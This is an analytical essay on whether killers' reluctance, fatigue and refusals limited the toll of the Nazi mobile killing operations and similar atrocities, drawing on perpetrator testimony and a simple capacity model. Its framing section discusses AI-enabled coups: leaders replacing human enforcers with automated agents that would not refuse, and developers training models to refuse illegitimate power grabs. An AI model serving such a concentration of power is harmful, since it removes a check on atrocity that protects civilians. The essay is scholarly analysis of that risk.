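# Perpetrator Reluctance and Fatigue as a Limit on Atrocity

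## The claim that reluctant killers limited atrocity, and how to test it

Perpetrator reluctance is the unwillingness people feel before or while they kill, torture or seriously injure a non-combatant. Many who feel it go ahead anyway. Perpetrator fatigue is a decline in the ability or willingness to continue that comes from repeating the act. Historians, psychiatrists and lawyers have described both among the people who carried out the mass killings of the twentieth century. People often infer that reluctance and fatigue kept those killings smaller or slower than the leaders wanted. Whether they did depends on how many more people would have died if none of the killers had minded.

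Much of the evidence comes from two episodes. After Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, the Einsatzgruppen, mobile SS and police units, followed the army and shot Jews, Roma and Communist officials. According to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Einsatzgruppen*, the units had about 3,000 personnel and, with help from other German forces, Romanian troops and local collaborators, shot more than half a million people in nine months. Over the whole occupation, at least 1.5 million Holocaust victims died by shooting or in gas vans on Soviet territory.

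Between April and July 1994, soldiers, militias and many civilians killed most of Rwanda's Tutsi minority. Verpoorten (2014), in *Rwanda*, starts from about 812,000 Tutsi alive just before the genocide and estimates that 512,000 or 662,000 were killed, depending on which count of survivors is used.

### The argument

Set out in full, the argument has four premises, though the last is really its conclusion.

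1. Many people are averse to killing or torturing, or wear out from doing it.
2. This held down the scale, pace or duration of past atrocities.
3. Automated agents (machines or software that select or carry out harmful acts without a person performing each one) would have no such aversion.
4. So past tolls understate what is possible in future.

The claim usually appears only in part. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from a research organisation that studies advanced AI, comes close to making all of it. It notes that even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers, and argues that advanced AI would let a leader replace them all, a concentration of power that "could lead to atrocities". But it is mostly concerned with people who might withdraw their support, rather than people who feel sick at having to kill. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) comes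 closer to describing that revulsion. It argues that autonomous weapons would lack the "natural inhibition" that people have against hurting one another, but grants that such weapons would not act out of fear or anger either.

The premise about machines should be that leaders could obtain automated agents without the aversion, because developers can also train an AI system to refuse. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article on the California Law Review's site, quotes the constitution that the AI company Anthropic wrote for its model Claude. That document compares the model to a soldier who might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, and it asks the model to refuse to help with illegitimate power grabs, even if the request comes from Anthropic. But developers can also choose not to train a system to refuse, and Forethought worries that heads of state will push for systems loyal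 to themselves.

The argument depends mostly on the remaining premise, the historical claim that reluctance limited atrocity. People can hate killing and still kill everyone within their reach, so evidence of aversion supports only the opening premise.

### Reluctance, fatigue, breakdown, refusal and defection

The argument also tends to be vague about what limited atrocity. At least five things could have done so, and their plausible effects differ a good deal.

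Reluctance by itself limits very little. *The Good Old Days*, a collection by Klee, Dressen and Riess of statements and documents from the German killing units, includes the account of a policeman named Togel. He belonged to a ten-man firing squad that shot several hundred people, perhaps a thousand, into a well on the steppe. He said that the psychological pressure had left him unable to recall how many times he had stood by the well. The squad changed over many times and the killing was finished within an afternoon, so if Togel's distress slowed him at all, it made no visible difference to the victims.

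Fatigue can do more to limit killing, since it shortens the time a man is useful to his commander or reduces what he does in a day. Breakdown, a psychological collapse that makes someone unable to continue, removes him altogether. Gustave Fix, who belonged to Sonderkommando 6, one of the smaller units into which the Einsatzgruppen were divided, said that numerous men became incapable of conducting executions and that others replaced them. Senior men could break down too. Lifton, in *The Nazi Doctors*, describes how Erich von dem Bach-Zelewski, a senior SS commander, was hospitalised with what the chief SS doctor called "psychic exhaustion" and hallucinations connected with the shootings. Losing a commander might matter more than losing a rifleman, because fewer people can take over the post.

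Refusal is an individual's open or evasive failure to carry out an order to harm. Kiebach, a teleprinter engineer with Einsatzgruppe C, fired about five shots at Rovno before he felt unwell and stopped. A soldier from the regular army took his carbine and his place in the line. Kiebach said he received no reprimand, and his stopping probably saved no one. Refusals can lower a toll only if there are many of them or they come from people whom leaders cannot easily replace.

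Defection occurs when a whole unit refuses orders or changes sides. Of the five, it is the most likely to stop an atrocity outright, because the leaders lose the force they were relying on and may also lose power. It is also the least closely connected to aversion to killing, since a battalion may change sides because it expects to lose the war or hasn't been paid. So evidence that leaders feared defection is good evidence that they needed people, but only weak evidence that those people were averse to killing.

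Fix added that some men, by contrast, "could not get enough of" executions and volunteered for them. A commander with a few such men can lose a number of reluctant ones without much trouble.

### A simple model

A little arithmetic helps to show when any of this changes the number of dead.

Killing capacity = men available × share willing × days each man lasts × victims per man per day

Toll = killing capacity or the number of victims within reach, whichever is smaller

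Refusal lowers the share of men willing to kill. Fatigue and breakdown reduce the number of days each man lasts, and reluctance may lower the daily rate of killing. Defection reduces the number of men. People are "within reach" if the killers can find and seize them before the campaign ends.

The numbers in the table are invented, but two of them are the right size for a real unit. Otto Ohlendorf, who commanded Einsatzgruppe D, said it had 400 to 500 men and killed about 90,000 people in a year. The other numbers were chosen to make the arithmetic easy.

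| Case | Men | Share willing | Days each lasts | Victims per man per day | Capacity | Within reach | Toll |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 500 | 80% | 100 | 10 | 400,000 | 90,000 | 90,000 |
| Willing share halved | 500 | 40% | 100 | 10 | 200,000 | 90,000 | 90,000 |
| Very few willing | 500 | 10% | 100 | 10 | 50,000 | 90,000 | 50,000 |
| Men wear out quickly | 500 | 80% | 10 | 10 | 40,000 | 90,000 | 40,000 |
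| Many more victims within reach | 500 | 80% | 100 | 10 | 400,000 | 1,000,000 | 400,000 |
| Many more victims, willing share halved | 500 | 40% | 100 | 10 | 200,000 | 1,000,000 | 200,000 |

In the starting case, the death toll would stay the same even if half of the willing men changed their minds. It would fall only if the willing share dropped below 18 percent. With a million people within reach, halving the number of willing men would save 200,000 lives.

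A limit is binding if removing it would have increased the number of victims or prolonged their suffering, other things being equal. In the starting case, one man in five is unwilling to kill, but this limit is not binding. If the unwilling men became willing, capacity would rise to 500,000, but there would still be only 90,000 people to kill. If a million people were within reach, the limit would be binding, because the same change would lead to another 100,000 deaths.

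The model leaves out time, a factor that favours the reluctance claim. At 4,000 victims a day, the killers in the starting case finish in about 23 days, and with half as many willing men they need 45. If the victims cannot leave, the delay changes only when they die. But if 1,000 of them escape each day, the faster campaign kills 72,000 people before no victims remain, and the slower one kills 60,000. Reluctance then saves 12,000 people, even though the killers have capacity to spare throughout.

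Flight also affected how many people were killed. Crimea had about 65,000 Jews before the invasion, according to the Mémorial de la Shoah's *The Holocaust by bullets, shootings in Ukraine*. Some 35,000 had taken refuge further east by the time the Germans conquered the region and about 8,000 were in the Red Army, which left about 23,000 for the killing units to find and murder. The refugees escaped because they had time to leave before the Germans arrived, which had nothing to do with the shooters' feelings. Verwimp (2004) studied a commune in Rwanda's Kibuye prefecture in *Death and survival during the 1994 genocide in Rwanda* and found better chances of survival in the sectors where Tutsi had not gathered at a football stadium. There too, the number of people the killers could reach depended partly on where people went.

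There is fairly direct evidence that the number of available victims limited the killing in one campaign. The mathematical biologist Lewi Stone used railway deportation records to study Operation Reinhard, the murder in 1942 of most of the Jews of German-occupied Poland. In *Quantifying the Holocaust*, published in The Conversation, he estimates that about 15,000 people were killed a day for 100 days and says that the killing slowed only as victims ran out. In a passage of his paper quoted by ScienceAlert, he adds that the operation could presumably have continued at that pace for many more months if there had been more people to kill. However, most of those victims died in gas chambers, so the figures don't show whether firing squads could also have kept killing for longer.

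Limited capacity may well have constrained the shooting campaign, but reluctance is not the only possible reason for that limit. According to the Jewish Virtual Library, by the summer of 1941 the SS and police lacked the manpower to kill all the Jews of the newly conquered areas "at one blow". That shortage would have existed even if every man had been eager. Lifton quotes Rudolf Höss, the commandant of Auschwitz, as giving two separate reasons for choosing gas: shooting could not have dealt with the numbers expected, and it would have burdened the SS men too heavily. Either reason might have been enough on its own.

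The model best fits killing by hand. It explains little about leaders who starve a population, because nobody performs a separate act for each victim. Applying it to torture would require counting hours of suffering as well as victims.

### A limit on the toll, or a cost to the leaders

Leaders whose men are wearing out can keep the number of victims up by giving the men leave, alcohol or bonuses, by sending more men, or by adopting new methods. In the row of the table where men last only ten days, the toll falls to 40,000. If the leaders send two more batches of 500 men, capacity rises to 120,000 and all 90,000 people die. Fatigue has then forced the leaders to use a thousand more men but has saved nobody, unless the extra time let some people get away.

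The German units tried to ease the strain on their shooters in several of these ways. Ohlendorf had several men fire at once so that none would bear direct personal responsibility. Togel remembered that the security service men got drunk after the shooting at the well, and that his own police unit was angry at getting no schnapps. Russell, who compares the shootings with Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, argues that many of the innovations in the field were meant to change the act of killing for the Germans who had to do it. The most elaborate measure was the gas van, introduced partly because of the strain on the shooters. But the vans took much longer to kill large groups, and the US Holocaust Memorial Museum describes shooting as the preferred method on Soviet territory throughout the occupation. The strain was evidently not severe enough to make commanders give up shooting.

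Reluctance and fatigue limit atrocity when leaders cannot overcome them, or decide that the killing is not worth the difficulty. Signs of strain among the killers therefore don't show that fewer people died. Better evidence would be an operation that commanders cut short or called off because too few men were able to go on, while victims were still within reach. Reluctance could even raise the death toll if it pushes leaders towards a faster method of killing.

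### Kinds of evidence and their weaknesses

Testimony from perpetrators is the richest source, but also the easiest to distrust. Even honest witnesses can misremember. Two men who were at Babyn Yar, the ravine outside Kyiv where German forces shot 33,771 Jews in two days, gave investigators conflicting descriptions. One described two marksmen in a ravine 150 metres long, and the other described three groups of about twelve in a ravine 400 metres long. Motive is a bigger problem than memory, because a man on trial has something to gain by saying he suffered. Mohamed, in *Of Monsters and Men*, a 2015 law article on perpetrators' psychological injuries, observes that the few who speak of their trauma in courts and truth commissions tend to present themselves as victims of circumstance.

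Records of refusal have a selection bias because they include only refusals that somebody noticed and wrote down. They omit men who quietly aimed wide or found a job in the kitchen.

Administrative documents have the great advantage of dating from the time, but officials wrote them to impress or persuade other officials. Klee and colleagues reprint two German situation reports on Kyiv. According to the first, from the day before the Babyn Yar massacre, there were plans to execute at least 50,000 Jews. According to the second, from five weeks later, the organisers had at first expected only 5,000 or 6,000. The number killed was well below the first figure but several times the second, so these reports alone don't establish whether the massacre stayed below what its leaders intended.

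In studies of battle, soldiers face enemies who shoot back, so a man who does not fire may simply be taking cover. The best-known figure is also doubtful. The US Army historian S. L. A. Marshall claimed that only 15 to 20 percent of American riflemen in the Second World War fired their weapons. Sharkey (2012), writing on robot weapons, repeats the claim and acknowledges very sharp criticism of Marshall's methods, but argues that other analyses of historical battles support the general finding.

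Laboratory experiments let researchers control who gives the orders and how, but nobody is killed in them, and a single session cannot show what happens to a person after many weeks. Workplace studies, chiefly of slaughterhouses, cover work repeated over months and years, but the victims are animals and the workers can resign.

Clinical surveys measure how killing affected perpetrators afterwards, which may be unrelated to how much killing they did. Mohamed discusses Anwar Congo, an Indonesian death-squad leader who claims to have killed a thousand people in the massacres of 1965 and has had nightmares and flashbacks since. His suffering may be genuine, but if his count is roughly right, it did not stop him from killing hundreds of people.

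Counts of victims and perpetrators come closest to the quantities in the model, but they are often poor. Tammes (2022), in *An Epidemiological Perspective on the Investigation of Genocide*, points out that population researchers have studied deaths in conflicts such as Darfur and Kosovo but have rarely studied genocide killings. For Rwanda, The Society Pages, a sociology site, reports that most estimates of Tutsi deaths are around 500,000 and that the Rwandan government's figure is an outlier. Stone's comparison uses 8,000 deaths a day for 100 days, or 800,000, which is nearly every Tutsi in Verpoorten's starting population. That total would mean the killers almost ran out of victims, whereas Verpoorten's lower figure implies that more than a third of the Tutsi survived. Court data can help estimate the number of killers, but it depends on whom neighbours accused, whom the authorities chose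 to pursue and which offences the court counted as taking part.

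## What the men who carried out the mass shootings of 1941 to 1943 reported

German officials were writing about strain among the shooters within six weeks of the invasion. Klee and colleagues reprint an activity report of 31 July 1941 whose compilers thought the men had coped well with the physical hardship. The compilers added that the large number of killings had made "extreme psychological demands", and that constant reminders of the political necessity had kept up morale.

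*Transition to Genocide, July 1941* (Kay, 2013) shows that for the first five weeks the Einsatzgruppen mainly shot Jewish men of military age. The order to shoot women and children as well reached the first unit, Einsatzkommando 9, at the end of July. An army psychiatrist whom Lifton interviewed after the war said that shooters had the greatest difficulty with women and especially children. The leadership therefore made the task more distressing at about the time its own officials were recording the shooters' distress.

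Russell quotes a letter of November 1941 in which the lawyer Helmuth von Moltke told his wife about a hospital for SS men who had "broken down while executing women and children". The next month Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, issued a secret order on the welfare of the killers. According to The Jewish Press, he held commanders personally responsible for any damage to their men's spirit and character. Lifton recounts that the SS general Bach-Zelewski went into hospital with severe stomach and intestinal ailments as well as hallucinations, so his illness was at least partly physical. None of these wartime papers was written as a trial defence, and together they make it very likely that the killers' strain was real.

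The men's own statements mostly date from after the war. Kiebach, the engineer who stopped after about five shots at Rovno, told investigators that he had felt as if he were in a dream, and that others laughed at him because he could not go on. August Becker, who inspected the SS's gas vans, supported Gustave Fix's account of men who could not continue. He said that commanders in the East complained more and more that their squads could not bear the stress indefinitely. He also said he knew of shooters who had ended up in mental asylums, but he did not say how many. Höss, the Auschwitz commandant, wrote of suicides and madness among the shooters, though he was repeating what he had heard.

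### How many men broke down

No count of the breakdowns appears to exist, whether of suicides, asylum admissions or men whom commanders sent home. The closest is an estimate by the psychiatrist whom Lifton interviewed, who had treated large numbers of Einsatzgruppen men. He thought that 20 percent of those who did the killing had symptoms such as severe anxiety, nightmares, tremors and bodily complaints. These resembled ordinary soldiers' reactions to combat but tended to be worse and last longer. By his account, about half of the affected men complained mainly that the work was unpleasant, while the other half, roughly one shooter in ten, seemed to have moral doubts about it.

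The estimate deserves some caution because the psychiatrist gave it from memory many years later, and the men who came to him for treatment may not have been typical. He was also estimating how many men had symptoms, such as nightmares, which would not necessarily have stopped them from shooting.

If the whole 20 percent had stopped for good and nobody had replaced them, killing capacity would have fallen by a fifth. In the invented starting case, where the killers had capacity to spare, everyone within reach would still have died, but in a region where they were short of capacity, up to a fifth of the victims might have lived. The real effect must have been smaller, since Fix and Becker both describe systems for coping with the loss of men. Lifton remarks that the troops' psychological problems did not prevent them from murdering 1.4 million Jews.

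### Who gained from describing strain, and who from hiding it

West German law gave defendants a reason to say they had suffered, because it distinguished between people who murdered wilfully and people who only assisted, and distress made a man look more like an assistant. In *The social dynamics of genocide* (*Holocaust and Genocide Studies*, 2024), Armelin examined the interrogations of men from Einsatzkommando 12, a subunit of Einsatzgruppe D. She warns that they spoke apologetically, agreed their answers beforehand or lied.

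Even so, very few of them claimed to have asked to be excused from shooting. One man said he and a comrade had asked, and had missed on purpose, and others said their commander, Gustav Nosske, avoided massacres. More men may have tried to get out of shooting than said so. The claim would have been easy to make and hard to disprove, but a man who said he had asked and been let off would also have shown that he had a choice, which was awkward for anyone who went on to shoot. Kiebach's remark that he escaped a reprimand is more believable because it too undermines the plea that shooters had to obey.

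Kay deals with self-serving testimony by looking for agreement between witnesses with different interests. Two officers of Einsatzkommando 9 were at odds over their conduct in 1941 and in court. Wilhelm Greiffenberger confessed and asked for extra hearings so that he could correct himself, while Gerhard Schneider claimed that he took part only because he feared injury or death. Yet they gave matching accounts of when their commander, Alfred Filbert, passed on the order to kill women and children. Private letters and official papers from the war similarly support what defendants later said about strain. But nobody at the time recorded how common strain was, so the psychiatrist's figure cannot be checked against wartime records.

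Commanders had reasons to keep quiet about men who could not cope. DW cites researchers who argue that many Einsatzgruppen leaders were newcomers with little or no police experience, and that Himmler and his deputy Reinhard Heydrich exploited their need to prove themselves. Jewish Virtual Library describes officers competing over how many people they had killed. Russell notes that reports to Berlin on shootings rarely mentioned psychological problems. Reporting many breakdowns would have made a commander look weak. But a commander who wanted fresh men or an easier method had an incentive to report such problems, so the complaints Becker described may have been exaggerated.

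Filbert's case shows that a commander could be under pressure to kill more people. Both officers said that his superiors had reprimanded him because his unit was shooting too few people. The unit had already killed at least 5,000 Jewish men by 20 July. Schneider's wording also suggests that Filbert had been putting off part of his orders, although Kay finds the statement unclear. If Filbert was reluctant, his reluctance did not limit the killing for long. Within days his men were shooting women, and soon afterwards children, and they reported killing the entire Jewish community of the town of Vileyka.

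### Men who got used to killing, or enjoyed it

Some shooters found that their distress faded as they repeated the act, a process called habituation, which could happen within a day. Walter Mattner, an Austrian police officer attached to Einsatzkommando 8, described one massacre in an October 1941 letter to his wife, which Simner quotes in an article for Warfare History Network. He wrote that his hand trembled while he shot the people from the first truck, "but one gets used to it", and that by the tenth truck he was aiming steadily at women, children and babies. He may have been boasting, but he was not defending himself in court. If many men were like him, a unit's capacity to kill would have grown with practice.

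Others volunteered, including Felix Landau, who joined the Einsatzgruppen at the end of June 1941, partly because of trouble with his girlfriend, according to WW2 Today's *A job of work for the Einsatzgruppen*. In his diary he wrote that it was strange to love battle and then "have to shoot defenceless people". He still shot them, and recorded that he was one of the three men who aimed at the heart. His unease is evidence of reluctance in the weak sense, a feeling he noticed but that changed nothing for the victims.

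Some killers appeared at ease. In October 1943, Elkhanan Elkes, a physician who headed the Jewish council in the ghetto at Kovno (now Kaunas, Lithuania), wrote to his son and daughter about the Germans he had watched. In the letter, quoted in Westermann (2022), he said they murdered with "inner calm" and ate their bread and butter with appetite while they mocked the victims. He wrote that they came back covered in blood, sat down in high spirits to eat and drink, and listened to light music on the radio.

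Elkes had no reason to excuse these men, though he could see only how they behaved in front of him, and a man who eats a good breakfast may still have nightmares. German testimony supports his account. According to Armelin, a former detective in Einsatzkommando 3 testified that a group of Gestapo men used to return to Kaunas drunk from the shootings and spend the evening boasting about the Jews they had killed. By December 1941, the men and helpers of their commander, Karl Jäger, had murdered almost 140,000 people. A year later, when travel and leave were hard to arrange, Jäger gathered his lieutenants for a weekend reunion at which they drank and swapped stories. The trouble they took to meet suggests that they had not found the killings unbearable.

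Friendship probably helped the distressed men as well as the eager ones. Einsatzkommando 12 combined security service men, detectives, ordinary police and Waffen-SS soldiers, who travelled, slept and socialised in separate groups. One policeman recalled that the men talked about the shootings within their own circles of comrades. Armelin argues that the men were more willing to go on killing because of the closeness within each group, a shared ideology, and a division of labour that let each man feel responsible for only part of the crime. A unit under considerable strain could therefore still do what its leaders wanted.

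### What the alcohol was for

Men often drank after the shootings, and scholars disagree about why. One view is that they drank to numb themselves. Lifton, who mainly studied the SS doctors at Auschwitz, thought drinking produced a kind of "group numbing" that helped the doctors adapt to the camp. He also quotes Höss's belief that most of the shooters relied on alcohol to do their work. Russell describes Filbert, who gave his men growing rations of vodka because morale had fallen.

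*Drunk on Genocide* (Westermann, 2021) argues that the killers were intoxicated with murder itself and celebrated it partly by drinking. In his 2022 essay, Westermann accepts that alcohol helped some men to cope and lowered the inhibitions of others. But as a wartime luxury it also made a good reward, and drinking together strengthened the group and let men show how tough they were. He points out that some defendants called the killings "only bearable when drunk" because this served them as a defence. Lifton also considered alcohol central to male bonding, so he and Westermann differ mainly over how much distress lay behind the drinking.

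The timing of the drinks is ambiguous. In the first Lithuanian massacres, the men got their schnapps after each shooting, so it could not have steadied their hands for that one, but it might have helped them forget and return for the next. Other details support Westermann. The policemen at the well on the steppe had completed the massacre without schnapps, so their anger at getting none seems to have been about missing a treat. After murdering 1,200 people from the Zbaraż ghetto in April 1943, the killers held an all-night party and made the Jewish council help pay for it. Some men threw parties when they reached 1,000 or 2,000 victims, which they are unlikely to have done to numb themselves.

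Himmler wanted the men to drink moderately after each operation, at comradely evenings of music and lectures. The SS and police repeatedly banned drinking on duty, evidently without much success. Leaders would hardly have kept issuing these bans if they had believed that their men could shoot only when drunk. Alcohol helped to keep the killing going, whether it dulled the men's distress or gave them something to look forward to.

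### Exhaustion at Babyn Yar

Exhaustion would have been most likely to slow the shooting at Babyn Yar, where the Germans killed 33,771 people on 29 and 30 September 1941. Kurt Werner belonged to Sonderkommando 4a, the unit at the centre of the massacre. In a statement that Klee and colleagues reprint, he said that the whole unit except one guard set out at about six in the morning. He spent the morning in the ravine, where he had to shoot continuously for part of the time and then loaded magazines for submachine guns while other men shot. In the afternoon he stood at the top and led people to the edge. The shooting ended at five or six in the evening, and the men were given schnapps again.

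Werner said that the work took "nerves of steel", but his account of the day also shows how the unit limited the strain on its men. A man who had shot for long enough could switch to another task in the massacre. According to Russell, the unit's commander, Paul Blobel, divided his men into groups of 30 that each shot for an hour.

If the shooting lasted ten hours a day, the killers murdered about 1,700 people an hour. Werner remembered three groups of about twelve marksmen, so each man would have killed about 47 people an hour, or one every 77 seconds. The truck driver Höfer remembered only two marksmen, but they would each have had to kill someone about every four seconds. Höfer admitted that he had looked only briefly, and he probably saw just one part of the ravine.

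With so many men taking turns, one tired shooter would not have delayed the others much. The killing stopped at nightfall and resumed at first light, and no witness mentioned a halt due to exhaustion. If the organisers had expected only 5,000 or 6,000 people, as the November situation report claimed, the killers murdered about six times that number without running out of men able to shoot. Exhaustion probably increased the number of men needed for the massacre, but it seems unlikely to have saved anyone, except perhaps a few who used the extra time to escape.

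The November report stated that some 75,000 Jews had been killed "in this way", but that it had become apparent the method would not solve the "Jewish problem". The remark may refer to the strain on the men, but the number of Jews still alive would explain it just as well.

Russell gives the shooters' distress a larger role. Friedrich Jeckeln, the SS and police leader who organised Babyn Yar, had his men shoot victims who were lying face down, so that the shooters did not have to look at their faces. Russell argues that such changes made killing faster and easier to bear, and that they best explain the sharp rise in the number of victims after mid-August 1941. If so, the shooters' distress had been holding the numbers down until then. But the leadership had also just extended the killing to women and children and sent thousands of extra men, either of which would have raised the toll even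 if the shooters had felt no distress. For a massacre eight weeks after Babyn Yar, Jeckeln chose a small group of experienced and apparently emotionless SS men as shooters, but he still wanted others on hand to relieve them.

### Victims whom the squads avoided shooting

The strongest evidence that strain was a real limit comes from the shooting of psychiatric patients. They often ignored instructions and panicked, which made them difficult to kill with a single shot. After Einsatzgruppe A had shot 748 patients in Lithuania, the army asked it to do the same at another institution. Walter Stahlecker, who commanded the Einsatzgruppe, refused and told Himmler that if the army considered such dirty work necessary, the army should do it itself. Russell reports that other commanders had similar trouble and that shooting patients stopped being a priority. By February 1942, Jäger's unit had killed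 138,272 people, of whom only 653 were patients.

Stahlecker's refusal may have let some patients live longer, and a few may have survived the war. It may also have been partly a quarrel with the army over who should do its unpleasant jobs. But Himmler had another unit available. In October 1941 he decided to fly gas vans and their crews to Novgorod to murder the patients of three psychiatric hospitals, because the army wanted the buildings.

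## Recorded refusals and defections by soldiers and police

The men of Reserve Police Battalion 101 could avoid killing more easily than most because their commander offered them a way out. The battalion had slightly fewer than 500 men, mostly middle-aged reservists from Hamburg whom the army thought too old to be useful. In *Ordinary Men*, Browning (1992) reconstructs what happened on 13 July 1942 from statements the men gave investigators in the 1960s. Early that morning, Major Wilhelm Trapp gathered them outside the Polish village of Józefów, where 1,800 Jews lived. With tears in his eyes, he told them to pick out the Jewish men who were fit to work and to shoot the women, children and elderly. Then he said that any of the older policemen who did not feel up to it could step out.

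One man stepped out. His captain, Wolfgang Hoffmann, began to berate him, but Trapp cut Hoffmann off. Another ten or twelve men then came forward. They handed in their rifles and waited for other work. The night before, a reserve lieutenant had told Trapp's adjutant that he would not help shoot defenceless women and children. The adjutant put him in charge of escorting the labourers to Lublin.

More men dropped out after the shooting began. Several asked their first sergeant, Kammer, for a different job, and he put them on guard duty or sent them to ride with the trucks. Two fathers asked Captain Julius Wohlauf, who told them they could lie down beside the victims, but Kammer let them go at midday. Others avoided shooting without asking. Some hid in the priest's garden, some searched houses for as long as they could, and some deliberately shot past the person in front of them. Browning estimates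 that 10 to 20 percent of the men assigned to the firing squads got out of shooting. The rest continued until about 1,500 people were dead.

The refusals had no clear effect on the number of victims. If 200 men made up the firing squads, each would have had to kill seven or eight people. If a fifth of them dropped out, the rest would have had to kill nine or ten. Officers complained during the day that the shooting was going too slowly. Trapp responded by calling in the company that was surrounding the village to guard the marketplace, which freed another company to shoot. A sergeant named Hergert then suggested that two men from each squad fetch the next victims while the others moved to a new spot, which sped up the shooting considerably. The thinner cordon may have let a few people slip away, but the refusals did not prevent the police from finishing the massacre that day.

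Two policemen remembered that nearly all the men had avoided shooting infants while searching the houses, but other witnesses contradicted them. If the two were right, the infants lived only a few hours longer, because their mothers carried them to the marketplace, and trucks took people from there to the woods to be shot.

Himmler sent someone else to shoot patients after Stahlecker refused, and Trapp handled refusals within his own battalion in much the same way. Unless refusers are numerous or hard to replace, commanders assign the killing to others.

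The battalion's later record fits that pattern. By November 1943 it had shot at least 38,000 Jews and put about 45,000 more on trains to the Treblinka extermination camp. Browning thinks the distress at Józefów affected how the Germans divided the work afterward. The policemen mostly cleared ghettos, and auxiliaries from the SS training camp at Trawniki were supposed to do the worst of the shooting on the spot.

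### Why most of the men kept shooting

Four years after Browning's book, Daniel Goldhagen studied the same battalion and explained the killings very differently. Browning says in his summary of the dispute that he had stressed conformity, deference to authority and the way men adapt to a role, pressures that obedience experiments also try to measure. Goldhagen thought that a deeply rooted "eliminationist" antisemitism made virtually all Germans want the Jews dead, and that the policemen killed out of conviction.

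*Hitler's Willing Executioners* (Goldhagen 1996) opens with Captain Hoffmann, who had been so angry when one of his men stepped out. Hoffmann once received an order to have his company sign a promise not to steal, plunder or take goods without paying. He refused in writing because he found the demand insulting to decent German soldiers. Goldhagen concludes that the killers were able to refuse orders, and that men who did not refuse to kill were acting on their own convictions. Hoffmann's letter is good evidence that they could refuse, but weaker evidence of the men's convictions, because it comes from one zealous captain who had good reason to describe his men as high-minded volunteers.

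Goldhagen and Browning also disagree about which testimony to trust. Goldhagen discards a policeman's claims that excuse his own conduct unless other evidence supports them, which excludes many accounts of men who hid or aimed wide. Browning accepts more of these claims, though he admits that some of his witnesses lied. The share of men counted as avoiding shooting would probably be below 10 percent under Goldhagen's stricter rule.

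Browning has pointed to the battalion's Luxembourgers, who were not German but apparently behaved like their comrades. But at Józefów they were escorting the labourers to Lublin, so their conduct that day is weak evidence of whether they would have shot. There is better evidence from Marcinkance, a village in the Białystok district, where a 17-man unit was supposed to deport the Jews and shot them instead. One man's protest led to a wartime inquiry. The officer who questioned the men was a fervent antisemite, so they had an incentive to exaggerate their part in the killing. Even so, Browning (1997) counts only four or five eager killers. Six or seven men stood at the fence and shot people who tried to escape, as ordered. Three apparently did not shoot, one protested, and one killed himself rather than report for duty.

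Nearly a third of that unit therefore kept out of the killing, which went ahead anyway. Both historians would agree that the Germans had enough men, but they differ over how secure that supply was. If the policemen at Józefów killed out of conviction, a few more refusals at the start would have changed little. But if most of them went along because everyone else did, a larger group stepping out might have drawn many others after it, just as the first man drew ten or twelve.

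### What happened to Germans who refused

The historian David Kitterman collected documented cases of Germans who refused to shoot Jews, prisoners of war or other unarmed people. His first collection contained 85. *Ordinary Soldiers*, a case study for military cadets by Prescott, Beorn and colleagues, reports that 49 of the 85 suffered no consequences. Only one man went to prison. Superiors reprimanded 15, transferred 14, investigated five and sent three to combat units at the front, and some men faced more than one of these measures.

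Kitterman later extended the collection to 135 individuals and groups. In 1995, according to Deseret News, he told a conference that none of them had died for refusing. The German army was willing to execute its own men. Its courts passed about 50,000 death sentences, some for offences as minor as stealing mail.

In November 1941, Klaus Hornig, a lieutenant attached to a police battalion in Poland, refused to take part in shooting 780 Soviet prisoners of war and told his men that the order was illegal. Other men shot the prisoners. An SS and police court tried Hornig for disobedience and for undermining the fighting spirit of his troops, but convicted him only of the second charge. He remained in the Buchenwald concentration camp until the end of the war, still drawing his pay. Deseret News reports that an order for his execution was on its way when the camp was liberated. This is only one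 case, but it suggests that the authorities could tolerate a man who quietly declined to shoot and were much more worried about one who encouraged others to refuse.

Most refusers caused far less trouble. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Case Study* says they risked being shunned or passed over for promotion, and that men could ask for guard duty or crowd control instead of shooting. A policeman who guarded the victims still helped to kill them and freed another man to shoot.

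Much of this evidence exists because defendants in postwar trials often claimed that they would have faced terrible punishment for refusing, and West German courts wanted to know whether that was true. At a retrial in Ulm of two men from a unit based at Tilsit, the historian Hans-Günther Seraphim testified that he had not found one case in which refusal led to serious punishment. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency reported his testimony in *German Expert Tells Court Nazis Could Reject Orders to Kill*. Seraphim evidently did not know about Hornig or did not count him. But defence lawyers had a strong reason to search for a man the Nazis had shot for refusing, and their failure to produce one is strong evidence that such executions were at least very rare.

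The collection is much less useful for estimating how often people refused. About a dozen men stepped out at Józefów in one morning, and dozens more may have avoided shooting later that day, so 135 cases can only be a small fraction of the total. The men who hid in the priest's garden are known only because prosecutors questioned their unit 20 years later.

The lack of punishment also does not prove that the killers knew they could safely refuse. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Study Punctures Myth About Members of the Nazi SS* reports Goldhagen's argument that it was "well known amongst the executioners" that they could transfer out of killing units. That may be true of men who had served in such units for months, but a soldier who received his first order to shoot civilians might never have seen anyone refuse, and could easily have expected severe punishment if he did.

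### One order to three companies

In October 1941, in occupied Belarus, Major Alfred Commichau, who commanded the 1st Battalion of the army's 691st Infantry Regiment, ordered his three company commanders to kill all the Jews in their areas. The companies were stationed in different small towns, so each officer had to decide more or less by himself, and each responded differently.

Hermann Kuhls, who belonged to both the Nazi Party and the SS, obeyed immediately. According to HistoryNet, he had all the Jews in his area shot.

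Friedrich Nöll, a schoolteacher in civilian life, was troubled by the order and at first ignored it. Two or three days later Commichau confirmed it in writing. Nöll asked for volunteers, got none, and then passed the job to his first sergeant, Emil Zimber, and stayed away. The soldiers were indignant when Zimber read them the order, but he told them that orders were orders and divided them into groups for rounding up, guarding and shooting. With help from local police, they killed 114 people in the village of Krucha, according to Prescott and colleagues. Beorn (2011), in *A Calculus of Complicity*, puts the number at 150 or more.

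No one in the platoon at Krucha would have volunteered to kill, but almost every man did as he was told, and those who didn't were easy to replace. Private Wilhelm Magel and a sergeant trained in theology deliberately missed, leaving their victim unhurt. Zimber had a local policeman shoot the victim and sent the two Germans back to guard the people still waiting in the square. Another sergeant, Leopold W., got himself excused beforehand by saying that "there were enough people who would do this voluntarily". He was wrong about that, but the killing went ahead without him.

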